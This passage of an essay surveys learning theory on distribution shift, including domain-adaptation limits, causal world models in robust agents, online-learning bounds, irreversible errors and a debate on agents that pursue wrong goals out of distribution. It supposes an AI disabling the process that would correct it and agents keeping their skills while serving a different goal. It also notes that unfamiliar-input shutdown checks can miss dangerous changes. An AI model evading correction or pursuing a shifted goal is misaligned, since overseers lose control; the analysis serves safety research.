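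*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David et al., 2010) proved that a learner needs both d and λ to be small, even if each input keeps the same label after the shift. A small λ is not enough, for example, for the robot that trained on wet planks that were dark and shiny and dry planks that were pale and dull. The rules "dark planks are slippery" and "shiny planks are slippery" always agree in training but always disagree in a town where the dark planks are dull and the pale ones shiny. One of the rules is right in both places, so λ is zero, but d is 1 and the robot cannot tell from its data which rule to use.

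A small d is not enough either. Ben-David and Ruth Urner showed this in 2012 with roughly the following construction. There are a million kinds of plank, and half of them, in no pattern, are slippery. The robot sees a random sample with labels. A new town uses either only the slippery kinds or only the safe ones, and the robot must choose between two rules, one that calls every plank slippery and one that calls every plank safe. One of these rules is perfect for the town. The two rules disagree on every plank in both places, so d is zero, and no kind of plank is more than twice as common in the new town as in training. Yet the robot can do no better than guess unless it recognises a kind it saw in training. With 100 labelled planks and 100 from the new town, the chance of that is about 1%. The problem shows up in λ, which is one half because either rule is wrong on half of the training planks.

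### When nobody knows what has changed

One way to try to predict an agent better is to assume that it is rational. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an agent that picks the best action according to an internal model of the world. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment.

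In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. A works for half of these patients and B for all of them. Each works for a third of the other patients. The AI then treats people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that match the training data exactly but differ on patients taking the second drug. In one model, A works for 20% of these patients and B for 80%. In the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned, so they cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

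The second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who already had that blood pressure, so B keeps its advantage among them. The training data do not show how the other 60% would respond. In the worst case, A works for all of them and B for none, which more than cancels B's advantage. With the same success rates, the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B if more than two thirds of the training patients had already had that blood pressure.

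An observer can sometimes use an agent's behaviour in training to rule out an action after a known change, mainly when the change produces conditions that were already common. If the agent learns only that some part of the environment has changed, and not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot rule out any action in any situation. The observer can narrow the possibilities by watching the agent in several environments, or by knowing what inputs the agent will receive in the new one.

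### What a robust agent must know

The missing knowledge in the medical example is causal, and the bridge example can have the same problem. Suppose 25% of bridges are mossy, and the planks are damp on 30% of the mossy bridges and 2% of the clean ones, or 9% of all bridges. For simplicity, assume the robot always falls on damp planks and never on dry ones. The same training data could arise because moss holds water and makes planks damp, or because damp planks grow moss.

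Now suppose a gardener plants moss on every bridge. If moss causes damp, 30% of the bridges will be damp, so crossing is worth 0.7 and the robot should take the detour, which is worth 0.9. If damp causes moss, still only 9% will be damp, and crossing is worth 0.91. A cautious robot could take the detour and lose at most 0.01. But suppose engineers then dry the planks on half of the bridges, and the robot does not know which half. Crossing is now worth 0.85 if moss causes damp and 0.955 if damp causes moss. A robot that always crosses loses 0.05 in the first case, and one that always takes the detour loses 0.055 in the second.

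Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, turn this into a general theorem. A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it predicts the effects of an outside change to any of them. They prove that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of such changes, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its reward. When the regret is small, the error in the model's probabilities is at most proportional to the regret, and when the regret is zero, the model is exact. Conversely, they prove that an approximate causal model is enough to find a low-regret policy for each change.

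The proof recovers the model from the point where the agent's choice switches. The robot takes the detour if it is told that moss now covers every bridge, and crosses if it is told that engineers have dried all the planks. It can also be told that the first change has happened with probability q and the second otherwise. If moss makes 30% of bridges damp, crossing is then worth 1 − 0.3q, which equals the detour's 0.9 when q is one third. An observer who knows the rewards and sees the robot switch at one third can calculate that 0.1 ÷ ⅓ = 30% of bridges are damp when moss covers them all.

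The observer learns from similar questions that 2% of planks are damp when somebody has removed all the moss. Since removing moss changes how often planks are damp, moss must be a cause of damp. A last question, with the moss left as it is, gives the overall figure of 9%, and the observer can use this to calculate that 25% of bridges are mossy. The observer has then reconstructed the whole model without inspecting any planks.

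A robot with some regret may switch too early or too late. If it can lose up to 0.01, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.30 and q = 0.37, and the observer's estimate of 30% could be between 27% and 33%. That range is still narrow enough to exclude the explanation in which moss has no effect.

The theorem covers only what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, which change a variable in a way that depends only on its own value, for example by fixing, shifting or reversing it. The agent must cope with these changes, and with random mixtures of them, for every variable that affects the reward. An agent that withstands fewer kinds of change may need to know less. The theorem doesn't cover shifts that introduce new variables or select cases in a biased way. It also fails in a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable increases the reward's variance without changing its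 average. The agent in the theorem knows what has changed. Coping with unannounced changes is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge.

A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment. The example meets this condition because the robot's choice of route does not make planks damp, but in most robot control the robot's actions do change its environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that robust agents must have learned a causal model even when their decisions affect the environment, as when an industrial robot moves around a plant and transforms the products in it.

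### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for tasks with many steps. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Suppose that for every such goal the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine each transition probability P to within

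√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method again looks for the point where the agent's choice switches. With its first action, the robot must commit to one of two goals for its next 100 steps onto a certain plank, either to slip at most k times or to slip more than k times. If the slip probability is 2%, the chance of at most one slip is 40% and the chance of at most two is 68%, so a good agent chooses "more than k" for k = 1 and "at most k" for k = 2. This switch shows that the slip probability is around 2%.

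The result does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate outcome of each action. Richens and colleagues prove that one can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from an optimal agent of this kind. For other agents, the recovered model is more precise the longer the goals they can achieve. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the recovered model was accurate on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half.

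An agent needs less knowledge to achieve many goals in a fixed environment than to be robust to many distribution shifts. If it knows how often moss and damp will occur together after each action, it can plan perfectly in the fixed environment without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction only when somebody interferes with one of them.

### Consequences for certificates

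These results mean that engineers cannot certify near-zero regret under every local change to moss and damp from logs alone. They would need to know which causes which, and they cannot determine that from more logs of the same kind. They can determine it by experiment. After they scrub the moss off 100 randomly chosen bridges, about two will be damp if moss causes damp, and about nine if it does not. Richens and Everitt point out that impossibility results about inferring causes from data are therefore also impossibility results about adapting to new environments.

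The proofs also suggest a way to audit an agent. Engineers could describe to the agent hypothetical changes in its environment, use its choices to reconstruct a model of that environment, and compare the model with experiments. A clear mismatch would show that the agent does not have the low regret its designers hoped for. A match would be weaker evidence of low regret, because the agent may still act badly in situations the auditors did not describe, or may respond to a described change differently than it would to the real one.

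Even a very capable agent may know little about rare disasters. With goals of up to 101 sub-goals and δ = 10%, the formula allows an error of about 0.00015 for a one-in-a-million transition, which is 150 times the true probability. The theorem about goals also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, so it doesn't cover fatal falls.

A causal model does not guarantee good behaviour either. It is enough to find a policy with low regret, but an agent can use the same model to pursue a different goal. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin were skilled at avoiding obstacles, and a better model of the level would have made them better at reaching the wrong place.

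### Can retraining keep up?

Developers can retrain a system as its situations change instead of predicting every shift in advance. Online learning, a branch of learning theory, gives guarantees for this without assuming any distribution. Suppose there are a million candidate rules and one of them is always right. The learner follows the majority of the rules that have made no mistake so far. Each time the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining rules, so it can make at most 19 mistakes, even if an adversary chooses every situation.

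Not every class of rules allows such a bound. If planks are slippery below some unknown temperature, an adversary can always pick a new temperature between the coldest safe reading and the warmest slippery one, so the learner can keep making mistakes forever. When no rule is perfect, the learner can give more weight to rules that have done well. On average, its total errors over T decisions exceed those of the best of N rules by at most √((T/2) ln N). With a million rules and a million decisions, the bound is 2,628 extra errors, or about 0.26% of decisions.

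Supporters of retraining argue that neural networks behave in much the same way in practice. A model may do badly when its inputs change, but developers can train it on the new inputs until it does well again. They can also train it on the strange situations that its own actions create, as DAgger does to reduce an imitator's errors. On this view, little that a system meets stays far from its training distribution for long, because developers keep adding the new situations to its training data.

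### Errors that cannot be undone

The guarantee assumes that the learner survives its mistakes and finds out about them. A firm with 10,000 delivery robots might accept 19 losses if the other robots learned from each one. A limit of 19 mistakes doesn't help a single robot that falls into the river on its first. A worse case is an AI system whose first serious error is to disable the process that would have corrected it.

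A bound on total errors also does not restrict when they occur. If the bound allows 2,628 extra errors and the system has made 1,000 by the time training stops, the other 1,628 could all occur in a row after deployment. Giving disasters more weight does not help, because if a disaster counts as 10,000 ordinary errors, the bound becomes 10,000 times as large and still allows 2,628 disasters.

The best reply from those who favour retraining is that developers only need a system that never does anything irreversible, rather than one that is right everywhere, and they can leave a wide safety margin around irreversible actions. They can also train a second system to search for inputs that would make the first one fail dangerously. This search needs to succeed only some of the time. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding a dangerous input that exists, 50 independent attempts will all miss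 it only 0.5% of the time. A tester that is good on average could therefore support a guarantee about the worst case.

The reply's weak point is its assumption that the attempts are independent. A tester that fails to recognise one kind of danger may miss it on every attempt, in which case more attempts don't help. The tester's success rate is also measured on some distribution of test problems, which the model it is checking may not resemble. The reply does shift the difficulty to a task that developers can practise before deployment, when missing a danger in a practice model does no harm. This makes the approach more promising than waiting for errors in the world, but it does not yet prove that no disaster will occur.

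Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that it is also infeasible to calculate how many mistakes a given model will make. They treat a language model's response to a restricted request as a series of yes-or-no predictions about whether each word fragment belongs to the safe response. The lowest limit on mistakes that any learner can guarantee is then the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses. Earlier work had shown that no fast program can approximate this dimension if a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that users cannot predict a model's mistakes, but see an advantage in this because attackers cannot predict them either.

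The exponential time hypothesis held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. An OpenAI system refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The argument that mistakes are unpredictable has therefore lost its main support, although neither refutation provides a fast way to approximate the number. Even while the hypothesis stood, the hardness result showed only that some sets of responses are hard to analyse, not that a real model's set is one of them. Whether mistakes can be predicted matters less than it seems to the dispute about irreversible errors, because Spelda and Stritecky count every departure from a preferred response equally. In their example the preferred answer has 13 word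 fragments, so the bound is 13 however much harm a wrong answer could do.

### Is distribution shift the right description?

Some critics think "distribution shift" is a poor name for the danger, because real-world conditions shift all the time, usually without harm. A model could also become capable enough during training to notice a harmful option it had always had, without any change in its environment. Defenders answer that such cases still fit the description, because either the model behaved badly in training and nobody noticed, or training did not include a similar enough situation. The critics reply that any disaster then counts as a shift by definition, since training contained no disasters, and that calling it one explains very little.

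The online discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution* begins with an argument by Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems from human feedback. He reasons that a harmful failure takes intelligence, and that gradient descent makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part is active in training. If he is right, a dangerous failure must use parts of the model that were already active in training, and researchers can look for those parts.

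According to the replies in the discussion, an agent so far from its training that its goals fail need not lose its abilities too. The same machinery can keep working while it serves a different goal, as a soldier who defects still knows how to fight. CoinRun is a small example.

Another participant suggests shutting a system down whenever its inputs look unfamiliar. If a factory robot opened an emergency exit, it would see daylight and open sky, which a program trained to compress images of the factory could not compress well. The objection is that a dangerous change may look ordinary. If a new machine on the factory floor contains its own AI system, the robot has never dealt with anything like it, yet the camera images may compress as well as before. And if the model itself changes so that it can recognise a new option in a familiar room, the inputs stay the same, so comparing them would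 not detect the change.
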